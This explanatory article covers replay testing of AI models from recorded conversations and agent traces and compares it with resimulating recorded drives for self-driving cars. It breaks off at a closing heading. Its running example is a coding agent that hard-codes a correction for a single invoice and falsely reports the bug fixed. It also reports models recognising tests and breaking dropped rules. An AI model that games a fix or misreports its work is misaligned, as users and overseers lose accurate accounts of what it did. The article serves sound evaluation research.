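# Starting AI tests from recorded deployment conversations and agent traces

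## What it means to start a test from a recorded interaction

Replay testing is a way to check how a new AI model behaves before its release. A tester takes the record of a real conversation with an older model, cuts it off at some point, and has the new model continue from there. Developers of self-driving cars do much the same when they rerun recorded drives with new driving software. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company uses this kind of test to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release.

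The log, or trace, is the stored record of the interaction. The prefix is the part of the log that the tester keeps as a starting point. The recorded model produced the responses in the log, and the candidate model is the one under test.

In an invented example, a programmer spends an afternoon repairing an invoicing program with a coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. The recorded session has 40 turns, where a turn is one message from the programmer plus everything the agent does before it stops and waits for the next message. At turn 31, the programmer writes that invoice 1047 comes out a cent too high and asks for a fix. The agent runs the program, opens the file that prints invoices, adds a line that corrects the total for invoice 1047 only, and reports that the problem is solved. At turn 32, the programmer tells the agent to remove that line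 and says the rounding is wrong.

### What the model receives and what the log keeps

A language model does not carry turn 30 around in its head when turn 31 begins. The application sends it the conversation again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, calls the interface stateless for this reason: each request contains the full history. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, so that the application sends only what is new.)

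OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, defines that history as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies, and tool messages hold what programs returned. When the model needs a tool, it writes a tool call. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the list, and calls the model again. Turn 31 of the invoice session took four model calls: one to run the program, one to open the file, one to add the line, and one to write the report.

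A good log preserves all of this in order. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that both keep such a log by default, with a timestamp on every event. The log of the invoice session would look roughly like this.

| Entry in the log | At turn 31 | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool list | House rules for the agent; the commands it may use | Application developers may never see the provider's own system messages |
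| User message | The complaint about invoice 1047 | Instruction files or comment threads behind the request |
| Reasoning | The model's working before each call | Both coding agents encrypt it |
| Tool calls | Run the program; open the file; add the line | Few |
| Tool results | The wrong total; the contents of the file | The state of the disk beyond what the tool returned |
| Reply | The report that the problem is solved | Few |
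| Metadata | Model name, times, token counts | Sometimes the model name |

The gaps matter because a replay can only give the candidate model what somebody stored. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 runs of GitHub's cloud coding agent. The run's own record often lacked the instruction file or the comment that started the agent, and a quarter of the runs did not record which model did the work. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for monitoring software, an application records model names and token counts by default but stores instructions and messages only if its developer opts in. The standard includes a warning that messages are likely to contain personal data. With the default settings, a tester could see a message's token count and when it arrived but could not replay it.

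A prefix should reproduce the input the recorded model received at the time, which is not always the complete transcript. ChatGPT truncates conversations that exceed the model's input limit, and coding agents replace old material with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such replacement in 9.7% of sessions. If the agent in the invoice session had summarised turns 1 to 24, a faithful prefix would contain that summary and the full text only from turn 25.

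### Three places a test can begin

The easiest way to test for the invoice shortcut is to write a prompt by hand, with a page of code, a wrong total, and a request to fix it.

Such prompts tend to be short because someone has to write every word, and because a short, self-contained task is easy to mark. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, one of which is to write a particular statistical sampler. In a real project that would be one request among many, and the benchmark leaves out the material that accumulates around it. The prompts are also selective. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's programme, describes the industry's usual tests as a mix of prompts that developers pick for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Because people write these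 prompts to provoke failures they have in mind, no one writes prompts to target failures that no one has foreseen. Few people write prompts for dull requests either, though these make up much of real use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of almost 18,000 coding sessions, found that the most common specific request was for help in understanding existing code.

The prompts also look like tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify each as real use or evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each conventional suite as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. One of those suites, SWE-bench, takes its problems from real GitHub issues, so a test built from real material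 can evidently still be recognised by its format.

A tester who wants a longer conversation leading up to the test can have a model write one. According to Anthropic's guide, earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, and OpenAI also lets developers supply assistant turns that its models didn't write. A model could write thirty plausible turns of invoice repair in a minute or two, with any crisis the tester likes at turn 29. But the error messages, the half-finished files and the programmer's growing impatience would all be one model's guess at what such a session is like, and the tester would not know how often such sessions occur.

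The tester supplies a real prefix the same way. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a reference page for developers, messages with the assistant role are presumed to come from the model's own previous interactions. So the candidate model receives the recorded model's thirty replies as if they were its own. This makes replay possible, but it also distorts the test slightly, because the candidate might have written quite different replies and now has to continue from the recorded model's. In exchange, the tester gets the messiness of real work and a sample that reflects how often different situations occur. If one session in a thousand involves an angry user, about one prefix in a thousand will too, provided the tester draws the prefixes at random.

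### Cutting the session at turn 31

The prefix for the invoice case consists of turns 1 to 30 and the programmer's message that opens turn 31. The tester deletes everything after that message: the special line for invoice 1047, the false report, and turns 32 to 40.

In a one-step replay, the candidate model produces only the next response. For example, it might run the program, open the file that does the rounding, correct it and report back. A grader, a second model instructed to look for a given misbehaviour, then labels the response.

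"One step" can involve many tool calls. Zhu and colleagues counted a median of two per request but an average of 10.8. The runs that Richards and colleagues collected averaged 45.6 calls, where a run is a single execution of the agent on a request. Each call needs a result. In turn 31, the candidate's first call matches the recorded one, so the recorded result still fits. Its second call opens a different file, and the log may have no result for it. Divergence, the departure of a replay from its log, begins at that second call.

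A continued replay goes on for further turns, so the programmer's messages have to come from somewhere. The recorded message from turn 32 doesn't work in this session because it opens by demanding the removal of a line that the candidate model never wrote. The candidate might apologise for the line anyway, or go looking for it, and either way the test would measure how a model handles a confused user. If the recorded message had asked for a new sales tax column instead, the tester could have safely reused it.

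A user's next message often depends on the last response. Baumann and colleagues found that users push back in about half of all turns, counting corrections, rejections, reports of failure and interruptions. Their sample consists of open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, and other people may be more patient. But a message can also depend on the previous response without objecting to it ("yes, the second option"), so half may well be too low an estimate of the share of messages that would no longer fit if that response were different.

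A perturbed replay starts from a log that the tester has deliberately changed, and the change is called the perturbation. For example, the tester could add one sentence to the programmer's message at turn 12, "No hard-coded figures anywhere, the auditor reads this code." The rest of the log stays the same, and the candidate model again responds to turn 31. A special line for invoice 1047 would now break an explicit instruction from nineteen turns earlier. By running the prefix many times with and without the sentence, the tester can see how much difference the instruction makes.

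But a small edit can make later turns incoherent. If the recorded model hard-coded a tax rate at turn 20 and the programmer thanked it, that exchange no longer makes sense with the new sentence in place. The tester then has to change turn 20 as well or find a better place for the sentence. Testers can perturb either a one-step replay or a continued one. In a continued replay, they can also introduce the change later, for instance through a tool result that reports a full disk.

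### Why a late state is cheap to reach

To get to turn 31 the candidate model only has to read. Model providers measure reading in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the sessions of Zhu and colleagues the model's input grew by an average of about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens from one model call to the next, and the median request took two calls. Allow 5,000 tokens for instructions and tool descriptions, and the prefix comes to roughly

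5,000 + (30 turns × 2 calls × 1,750 tokens) = 110,000 tokens.

That is close to the 119,000 or so tokens of earlier context that the researchers measured at a typical call. The candidate reads these tokens once and outputs far fewer. At the median of 214 tokens per call, a four-call response has fewer than 900 tokens.

Running the session from the beginning would take 60 model calls before turn 31, and each call has to process everything that came before it. The total is 60 × 5,000 tokens for the instructions plus 1,750 × (0 + 1 + … + 59) for the growing history, or about 3.4 million input tokens, some thirty times as many as starting from the recording. The difference in price is smaller because providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text that they still have in temporary storage from the previous call. With that discount, the input costs about four times as much, before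 adding the cost of the output from those 60 calls.

The larger saving is people's time, because a replay skips the waiting for the human. That waiting took up 92% of the elapsed time in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues measured. A few sessions that users left open for days inflate this figure, but it is still 64% with every wait capped at an hour.

Even with unlimited money and patience, a fresh run would be a poor substitute, because it would almost certainly never reach this turn 31. The candidate model would do something different at turn 2 or 3, the programmer would respond to that, and invoice 1047 might never come up. With a recorded prefix, a tester can put two candidate models in the identical state, or put one model in it a thousand times. The candidate can see what the recorded model did, but not any reasoning that the log has encrypted or left out. This hardly matters for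 a rounding error, but it matters more if the tester wants to know whether a model sticks to a plan over many turns.

### How often, and whether at all

Williams and colleagues distinguish two purposes for replays. One is to find out how a model responds under stress in situations that almost never arise. The other is to learn what it will do in ordinary use, and how often. A number that is useful for one purpose can be badly misleading for the other.

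Estimating a rate requires a random, unaltered sample. Suppose a tester randomly draws 100,000 prefixes from recent traffic, replays each once, and finds 40 responses in which the candidate model fakes a fix. The forecast is 40 in 100,000. If the sample doesn't include the invoice session, the tester should not add it just because it looks interesting.

A tester searching for a failure, by contrast, picks turn 31 because the recorded model cheated there, adds a looming deadline, and replays it 1,000 times. If the candidate cheats in 200 of the replays, the tester knows it can cheat. But the 20% rate can't predict how often it will cheat in deployment without an estimate of how common such situations are, because the tester chose the situation and then made it worse. If one conversation in 50,000 is like this one, such conversations would produce about one faked fix per 250,000 conversations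 overall.

It is also a mistake to treat a random sample with no failures as proof of safety. OpenAI says that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily. OpenAI therefore keeps its adversarial tests and its red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. A perturbed replay belongs with these tests, even when only one sentence of the log has been changed.

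## How recorded drives are rerun with new driving software

Developers of self-driving cars were rerunning recorded drives years before OpenAI published its method for conversations, and their studies show in some detail where replay fails. Their replays are also easier to check than replayed conversations, because cars obey physics and testers can often calculate what should have happened.

### From a recorded drive to a score

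A test car records its position, its speed, and the output of its cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. A tester uses these recordings to reconstruct the lanes, the traffic lights, and the path of every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian. New driving software then replaces the original driver, whether human or software, in the reconstructed scene. The tester runs the scene and scores the result, usually for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and progress along the route.

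Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), a guide from a company that sells simulation software, distinguishes two ways to rerun a recorded drive by what each can show. Plain playback shows what happened. It streams the recorded sensor data through the new software, but the car still follows its original path. This is an open loop, because the software's outputs don't affect what it receives next. Playback is a good test of perception, the part of the software that detects and identifies objects, but it is useless for testing a decision to brake, since the next camera image still comes from a car that didn't brake.

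Resimulation shows what would have happened if the new software had been driving. A simulator calculates how the car would move under the new software's steering and braking, then bases the software's next input on the car's new position, so the simulation runs in a closed loop. For example, if a pedestrian stood 12 m ahead of the recorded car, and the simulated car has braked and is now 3 m behind the recorded car's position, the simulator has to place the pedestrian 15 m ahead.

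During road tests, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when something looks wrong. From that point the recording contains the human's driving, so it doesn't show whether the software would have crashed. To find out, engineers resimulate the drive with the software left in control. If it stops the car in time, the takeover was unnecessary. If it doesn't, the engineers can repair the software and rerun the same few seconds with the repaired version.

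Applied Intuition also recommends resimulating a stretch of road where nobody took over, as a control, to check that the simulated car stays close to its recorded path. Sometimes it strays for mundane reasons. For example, if the cloud computer is slower than the one in the car, the software reacts late and the result changes from run to run.

### A false collision

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a safety report from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a hypothetical case that shows the standard failure of these reruns. A self-driving car starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the car behind never has to slow down. In the resimulation, the software keeps braking, and the car behind drives into it because it still moves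 as it did in the recording.

Some invented numbers show how fast this happens. Both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 m apart, and the software brakes at 3 m/s². The replayed follower holds its speed, so the gap shrinks by ½ × 3 × t² and reaches zero when

t = √(2 × 20 / 3) ≈ 3.65 seconds.

The simulator reports a rear-end collision at 11 m/s, about 40 km/h. If the follower instead reacts after one second and brakes as hard as the car in front, it travels 15 m farther than that car because of the delay and stops 5 m behind it.

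| Time after braking starts | Distance of braking car from its recorded position | Gap to replayed follower | Gap to reacting follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 18.5 m | 18.5 m |
| 2 s | 6 m | 14 m | 15.5 m |
| 3 s | 13.5 m | 6.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 3.65 s | 20 m | Collision | 10.5 m |
| 6 s | 52.5 m | | 5 m, both stopped |

The collision is false only if the driver behind was alert enough to react within 1.33 seconds. With a slower reaction, 20 m is not enough to avoid a crash. The recording doesn't show how quickly the driver would have reacted, because the driver had nothing to react to.

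Replayed traffic can also hide danger. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that changing lanes narrowly in front of another car may look safe because that car keeps to its recorded path. A real driver might brake suddenly or swerve into someone else.

### Keeping the replay usable after it leaves the record

The simplest remedy is to stop the rerun early. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded drives, gives the software one set of real sensor data and has it commit to a path for four seconds. The simulator moves the car along that path while the other traffic follows its recording. The software receives no later sensor data, which avoids errors in that data but also prevents the software from correcting a mistake. The false collision above would still occur just within the four seconds. A two-second limit would exclude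 it, but would also exclude every genuine collision that takes three seconds to develop.

Another remedy is to let the surrounding traffic react. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how hard a driver accelerates. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give it as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²],

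where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the safety margin. The constants a and δ set how briskly the car pulls away. On an empty road the car accelerates until it nears its target speed. As the gap shrinks towards the safety margin, the last term grows and the car brakes.

Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) measured the difference this makes in *Waymax*, a simulator from Waymo. They trained a planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, among replayed cars. It then collided in 8.67% of test runs with replayed cars and 4.91% of those with reactive ones. The planner was crude, driving about twice as far as the human had in the same time, so the percentages matter less than the gap between them. Some of the collisions were presumably like the one in the braking example.

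But reactive cars can give way too readily. The same researchers trained a second planner among cars that always brake to avoid a collision. It collided in 6.5% of runs with such cars and in 25% with replayed ones. They believe it had learned to rely on other cars to brake. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that generates new sensor data but keeps the recorded traffic, gives as one reason for this choice that reactive models can be unstable or unrealistic.

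Making the traffic reactive also creates a mismatch with the recorded drive. When Dauner and colleagues sent a simulated car along the human driver's recorded path, it scored 94 out of 100 among replayed cars but only 80 among reactive ones. The human had driven well, but the recorded path couldn't adapt to the changed traffic.

Testers can at least measure how far a replay has strayed. Waymo's *Waymax* page defines log divergence as the straight-line distance between the simulated and the recorded position:

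d(t) = √[(x_sim − x_log)² + (y_sim − y_log)²].

The second column of the table above lists this distance for the braking car. Testers can use it to judge when to stop trusting the result, though measuring it doesn't make the rerun more accurate. Applied Intuition's *Log Management Handbook* (2022) warns that closed-loop resimulation can become inaccurate once behaviour differs too much from the recording. It doesn't give a safe distance, and there probably isn't one that fits every scene, because six metres matter a lot with a car close behind and hardly at all on an empty road.

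Sensor data is the hardest part to repair. Once the car is two metres to the left of its recorded path, every recorded camera image comes from the wrong place. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early solution from the self-driving truck company Waabi, turns a single recorded drive into a scene that software can drive through. It reconstructs the static background and the moving objects separately, then generates camera and lidar data from new positions. A learned network fills in surfaces that no sensor recorded.

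In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) generate views before the test for positions the car might reach after four seconds, spaced half a metre apart sideways and five metres apart along the road. The software responds first to the real scene and then to all the generated views. Views close to where its first response would have taken the car count most towards the score. This tests whether the software can recover from a small error. A computer can run all the views in parallel.

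Waymo announced its current system, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and it produces camera and lidar data together. A simulation can begin as a recorded drive and continue along a route that the car never took. Waymo says that scenes reconstructed only from recordings break down visually on such routes because they lack recorded views, while its generated scenes stay realistic. The model still can't recover facts that the recording missed. If a parked van hid a driveway from the recorded car, the model can generate a plausible driveway, but it can't establish whether a car was about to come out of it. The announcement includes example scenes but no measurements of how closely driving in them matches driving on the road.

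### Changing the scene on purpose

Once a resimulation works, a tester can also vary the scene to see what would have happened in slightly worse conditions. In the braking example, a follower with a one-second reaction time needs a gap of 15 m, so rerunning the scene with gaps of 18, 16 and 14 m will produce a collision only in the last run. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the follower needs the entire original gap of 20 m. Engineers call this systematic variation fuzzing. Applied Intuition's handbook suggests it for a car that cuts in, moving the car closer in each run until the software fails.

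Engineers can also make larger changes to a recorded drive. Applied Intuition's examples are adding a pedestrian, altering another car's speed, changing the weather, and restarting a sensor mid-drive. Yang and colleagues took a white sedan that had turned left in the recording and made it swerve back into the test car's lane. With the World Model, Waymo's engineers can change the weather or the time of day by typing an instruction.

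Physical limits help testers detect some unrealistic changes to a recorded scene. Waymax, for instance, flags any vehicle movement that would require more than 6 m/s² of acceleration or an impossibly tight turn. But these checks can miss how other drivers would react. If a car is changed to cut in five metres closer, the driver behind it might have braked, and the tester has to anticipate that or supply a traffic model that simulates it. Altered AI logs have no equivalent to the physical checks.

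### Takeovers in Phoenix and fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo used resimulation in its 2020 safety report to count collisions that its safety drivers may have prevented. The report covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a safety driver, and another 65,000 miles driven without one up to September 2020.

For each takeover, Waymo let the software continue from the car's recorded position and speed, then checked whether its simulated path overlapped with anyone's recorded path. Waymo did not immediately count an overlap as a collision, for the reason given in the braking example. It first replaced the other road user's recorded movement with movement generated by a response model, which was based on human behaviour in real collisions and near-collisions, and reran the scene. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact.

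The cars had 20 real contacts, and simulations of 27 takeovers also ended in contact. Two of the real contacts happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it, so Waymo counted them by their simulated outcome. This gives 18 real and 29 simulated contacts, 47 in all. Waymo expected none of them to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

Most of the total therefore depends on how Waymo modelled other people. For simplicity, each response model produced a single fixed reaction to a given situation. In the braking example, a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds avoids contact and one who reacts in 1.4 seconds does not, so a fixed model predicts contact for every driver or for none. Some cases also required a judgement about a particular person. In one, a driver was coming the wrong way down the lane late at night. Waymo assumed that this driver was impaired or exhausted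 and would not have swerved, so the simulation ends with a 29 mph impact against a stationary Waymo car. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that simulated collisions might not have occurred in reality, and that a distracted driver could have turned a simulated near miss into a crash.

They resimulated each takeover with the software version that was driving at the time. Engineers had since used those takeovers to improve the software, so testing the latest version on them could have been misleading.

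A second Waymo study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), used crashes that did not involve Waymo's cars. It looked at every fatal crash in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, from 2008 to 2017. Of the 107 crashes, 72 had usable records and suited the test. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police files, without being told what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them.

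The researchers timed the approach of the vehicle driven by Waymo's software so that it would reach the collision point at the same time as the other vehicle unless the software took action. Without this timing, if the original driver had been speeding and the software was not, the two vehicles might miss each other by seconds, and the test would count as a success that proved little. The researchers assumed that the other driver did nothing to avoid the crash, even where the real one had braked. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

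Scanlon and colleagues distinguished the initiator, who made the unexpected move that led to the crash, from the responder, who had to deal with it. In the initiator's place, the software avoided all 52 crashes, which mostly required only stopping at red lights, waiting for a gap before turning, or staying in the lane. The responder's role was a harder test, and there the software avoided 32 of 39 crashes, made four less severe, and left three unchanged. In all three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

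The study deliberately makes the test harder by using an unresponsive driver, which caused false collisions in the braking example. This makes the 32 avoided crashes more convincing. But most reconstructions may have made the test easier by leaving out the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the car's view or escape route. Rerunning crashes caused by humans also can't reveal the crashes that only self-driving software would cause, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge.

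### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Researchers would like to rely on open-loop scores because closed-loop simulation is slow and expensive. But the traditional open-loop score, displacement error, is a poor guide to how the software performs in closed-loop simulation. It is the average distance between the path the software proposes and the path the human drove.

Dauner and colleagues tested planners on nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and found that open-loop and closed-loop scores tended to move in opposite directions. One planner received only the centre line of its route and its own recent movement, with no information about other cars. It had the best open-loop score of any planner they tested, 86 out of 100, but scored between 50 and 54 in closed loop because its small errors added up until it left the road. A simple rule-based planner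 scored 38 in open loop and 76 or 77 in closed loop. It sometimes picked a different lane from the human driver, which lowers the open-loop score even if the lane is safe.

Later comparisons found no reliable relationship between displacement error and closed-loop scores. Cao and colleagues saw almost no correlation across 83 planners. Wang and colleagues used published results for seven planners and got a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving. With so few planners, that result could easily be due to chance.

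Scoring the consequences of a path works much better. NAVSIM scores a proposed path on whether it hits anything, leaves the road or makes progress, regardless of whether a human would have chosen it. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners' NAVSIM scores with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. Cao and colleagues found that a single-stage open-loop test of this type accounted for about 70% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, and that adding their prepared views raised this to 80%. But the 83 planners in that comparison received the true positions of other cars instead of camera images, so it did not test whether the generated images were good enough.

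Open-loop scores can still mislead someone choosing between two good systems. Of the eight planners Wang and colleagues tested, SafeDrive was the best at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. It ranked third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. The researchers suggest that small tendencies add up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost nothing, but over several minutes it misses a green light, falls behind and eventually runs out of time. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states more generally that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them.

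For a developer, the more practical comparison is between successive versions of one system, and the evidence conflicts on whether open-loop results predict closed-loop ones in that case. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a shared mathematical trend as developers scaled up a single type of model. But *iPad* (2025) reports that, among 20 versions of its driving model saved during training, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, possibly because the replayed cars don't react.

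Easy scenes also hide differences between planners. In the recordings behind NAVSIM, a car that just keeps its speed and direction scores 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. NAVSIM removes the trivial scenes and those with faulty labels, and on the remaining scenes the same car scores 22% and the humans 95%. The filtered set is far better at telling planners apart, but its failure rates no longer represent ordinary driving.

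All these studies use another simulator as the standard of comparison, so even a perfect correlation would not show how the software drives on a real road. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, treats open-loop scores as proxy evidence and recommends pairing at least one test on real recordings with one in reactive simulation.

### What carries over to language models

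A one-step replay of a conversation resembles an open-loop driving test, because it ends before anyone reacts to the candidate model's response. The driving results suggest that the way the tester scores that response matters a great deal. Scoring it by similarity to the recorded reply would repeat the mistake of displacement error, which penalises good alternatives and rewards imitation. Checking whether the response deceives the user or breaks an instruction is more like checking whether the car hits anything.

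The snowball problem also applies to AI tests. If a candidate model tends to leave small things unfinished, a test that starts at turn 31 of the invoice session will miss the problems this habit would have caused by then. Testers can also do the equivalent of the control run by replaying the recorded model on its own logs and checking that it misbehaves about as often as it did in real use.

Language models are easier to test than driving software in one respect. For a conversation without tools, a complete prefix is exactly what the model would receive in deployment, so testers don't have to reconstruct the input, as they do when a rerun drive needs a view of the street from a new angle.

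The other party's reaction is much harder to predict in a conversation than on the road. Cao and colleagues could prepare for a car's next four seconds because they assumed that it would speed up or slow down by at most 4 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car's possible positions after four seconds span about 64 m of road, and in practice 20 or fewer views covered a scene. Waymo could describe a driver's emergency response with a few quantities, such as reaction time and braking ability, but only for the few seconds after a takeover. A user who reads an unexpected reply may thank the model, object, change the subject or close the window, and physical limits don't rule out any of these. Log divergence also has no good equivalent in conversations, because changing every sentence of a reply can leave the user's next message the same, and adding a single "not" can change everything that follows.

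## Choosing which conversations to replay and where to cut them

A replay can go wrong before the candidate model responds if the log lacks something the recorded model had access to, or if the tester picks conversations unlike the ones the candidate will handle after release.

### What a usable log contains

In *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how many agents a company's servers can handle, so they needed recordings that they could resend to a model word for word. Their list of what to record also suits a safety test. It includes the messages, tool calls, tool definitions and request settings, such as the amount of reasoning the application requested. None of the existing trace formats they examined kept enough to resend an agent's requests exactly, so they put a recorder between the agent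 and the model to copy each request in full.

Traces can easily lack tool definitions, because these too are opt-in under OpenTelemetry's standard. Without them, the candidate model in the invoice session couldn't run the program or edit the file. It might explain how to fix the rounding instead. The tester would then count that as good behaviour, even though the model had no chance to fake a fix.

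A missing instruction can have the opposite effect. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then asked for something the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule when it was in view, but the models did the prohibited thing in 47% of trials when it was missing. If the grader knows a rule that is missing from the log, an obedient model will look disobedient. This can easily happen with memory, the notes that an application saves from earlier conversations and adds to new ones, because the rule may never appear in the conversation. A missing attachment causes a simpler problem. If a user asks whether clause 4 is normal and the contract is missing, the candidate can only ask for the contract or make something up.

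Summaries are harder to handle. When a summary replaced the earlier conversation, the models Chen tested broke the rules in 30% of trials. In a smaller comparison, five models never broke rules that were in the summary but broke 38% of those left out. So a tester who restores the full transcript to make the test more faithful may find no violations where real users would see many.

Real summaries often drop rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied a programming task with three rules against cheating and found that the first summary dropped about one of them on average. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that at most 28.6% of such side instructions survived in natural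 coding sessions.

Even when a replay copies the summary exactly, the recorded model usually wrote that summary, and the candidate would have written a different one. When Chen had models continue from each other's summaries, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 1 of 15 trials with its own summary and in 8 of 15 with one written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A replay from a recorded summary therefore partly measures how well the recorded model summarizes. If the log still has the original text, the tester can have the candidate write a new summary and compare the results.

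There is no fully satisfactory way to handle hidden reasoning. Some applications pass a model's earlier reasoning back to it on later calls. When Salle and colleagues deleted that reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while two other models did no worse. So a log without reasoning may handicap some candidates and not others. But *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds tests from agent logs, deliberately removes the recorded model's reasoning because it could mislead the candidate. After release, the candidate could draw on its own earlier reasoning, which no log contains.

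### Drawing turns or drawing conversations

Suppose a service has 100 conversations, 90 with 2 user turns and 10 with 20. That makes

90 × 2 + 10 × 20 = 380 turns.

Picking user turns at random will take 53% of prefixes (200 of every 380) from the longest tenth of conversations. Picking a conversation at random first, and then a turn within it, reduces that share to 10%.

| How the tester draws | From long conversations | Cut at turn 11 or later |
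|---|---|---|
| Any user turn | 53% | 26% |
| A conversation, then any of its turns | 10% | 5% |
| A conversation, always at its last turn | 10% | 10%, all at turn 20 |

Whether to sample by turn or by conversation depends on what the tester wants to count. Sampling by turn estimates the share of replies that go wrong. Williams and colleagues sample this way and report misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. Sampling by conversation gives every conversation the same weight, however long it is.

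Drawing by turn also covers late states much better, and these are where a model may have forgotten an instruction or built on its own earlier mistake. In this example, it yields five times as many late prefixes as picking a conversation and then a turn. But all 100 late turns come from the same ten conversations, and if one user spends twenty turns on the same spreadsheet, those are hardly twenty separate pieces of evidence. This is less of a problem when drawing from millions of conversations, because two draws will seldom come from the same one, though heavy users still count for more, as they do in real traffic.

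### Cutting at a message or at a decision

Williams and colleagues cut directly after a user message, so the candidate makes every decision in the reply. Min and colleagues cut at a particular decision, often in the middle of the agent's work. To test an action, they cut just before the recorded model took it. To test how a model handles a failure, they keep the failed command and its error message but remove the recorded model's response. To test what a model claims about its work, they cut after the work is done, just before the recorded model made its claim.

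A test of honest reporting would cut the invoice session after the agent has added the special line for invoice 1047 but before it reports success. The candidate would find the faked fix in its own history and have to decide whether to admit it. If the cut came earlier, at the programmer's message, the candidate might fix the rounding properly and never face that decision. The later cut always presents that decision, but it shows only how the candidate would report a trick that it might never have used.

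Min and colleagues keep a prefix only if it contains the information needed to respond well and the decision is still open at the cut. They also skip points where the surrounding software determines the next response, for example by requiring a summary.

### Whose conversations OpenAI used

For its ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI used conversations with the Thinking versions of its GPT-5 models, which reason before they answer. It included only users whose settings allowed this use. It left out Temporary Chats and conversations from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API that other companies use to build applications, and Codex. It also left out conversations with file attachments, which its software couldn't process.

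| Model in the log | Date of last user message | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

"Deployment" in these forecasts means ChatGPT without attachments, for users who let OpenAI use their data. That covers a lot of traffic but excludes most cases where a model handles a company's documents or runs inside someone else's product. Leaving out attachments probably matters even within ordinary ChatGPT use, because uploaded files allow errors that typed questions don't, such as misquoting a contract.

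Williams and colleagues applied the same exclusions to real traffic after release, so comparing their forecasts with that traffic can't show how much the exclusions matter. Suppose the included conversations account for 60% of a service's replies and have 10 failures per 100,000 replies, while the rest have 50. A forecast of 10 would match the measured rate exactly, but the rate for the whole service would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26.

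OpenAI studied coding agents separately, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from its own employees. It sampled them at random, but only from sessions for which it had the complete state of the code. Employees of an AI company may also use a coding agent differently from its customers.

### Old conversations and recent ones

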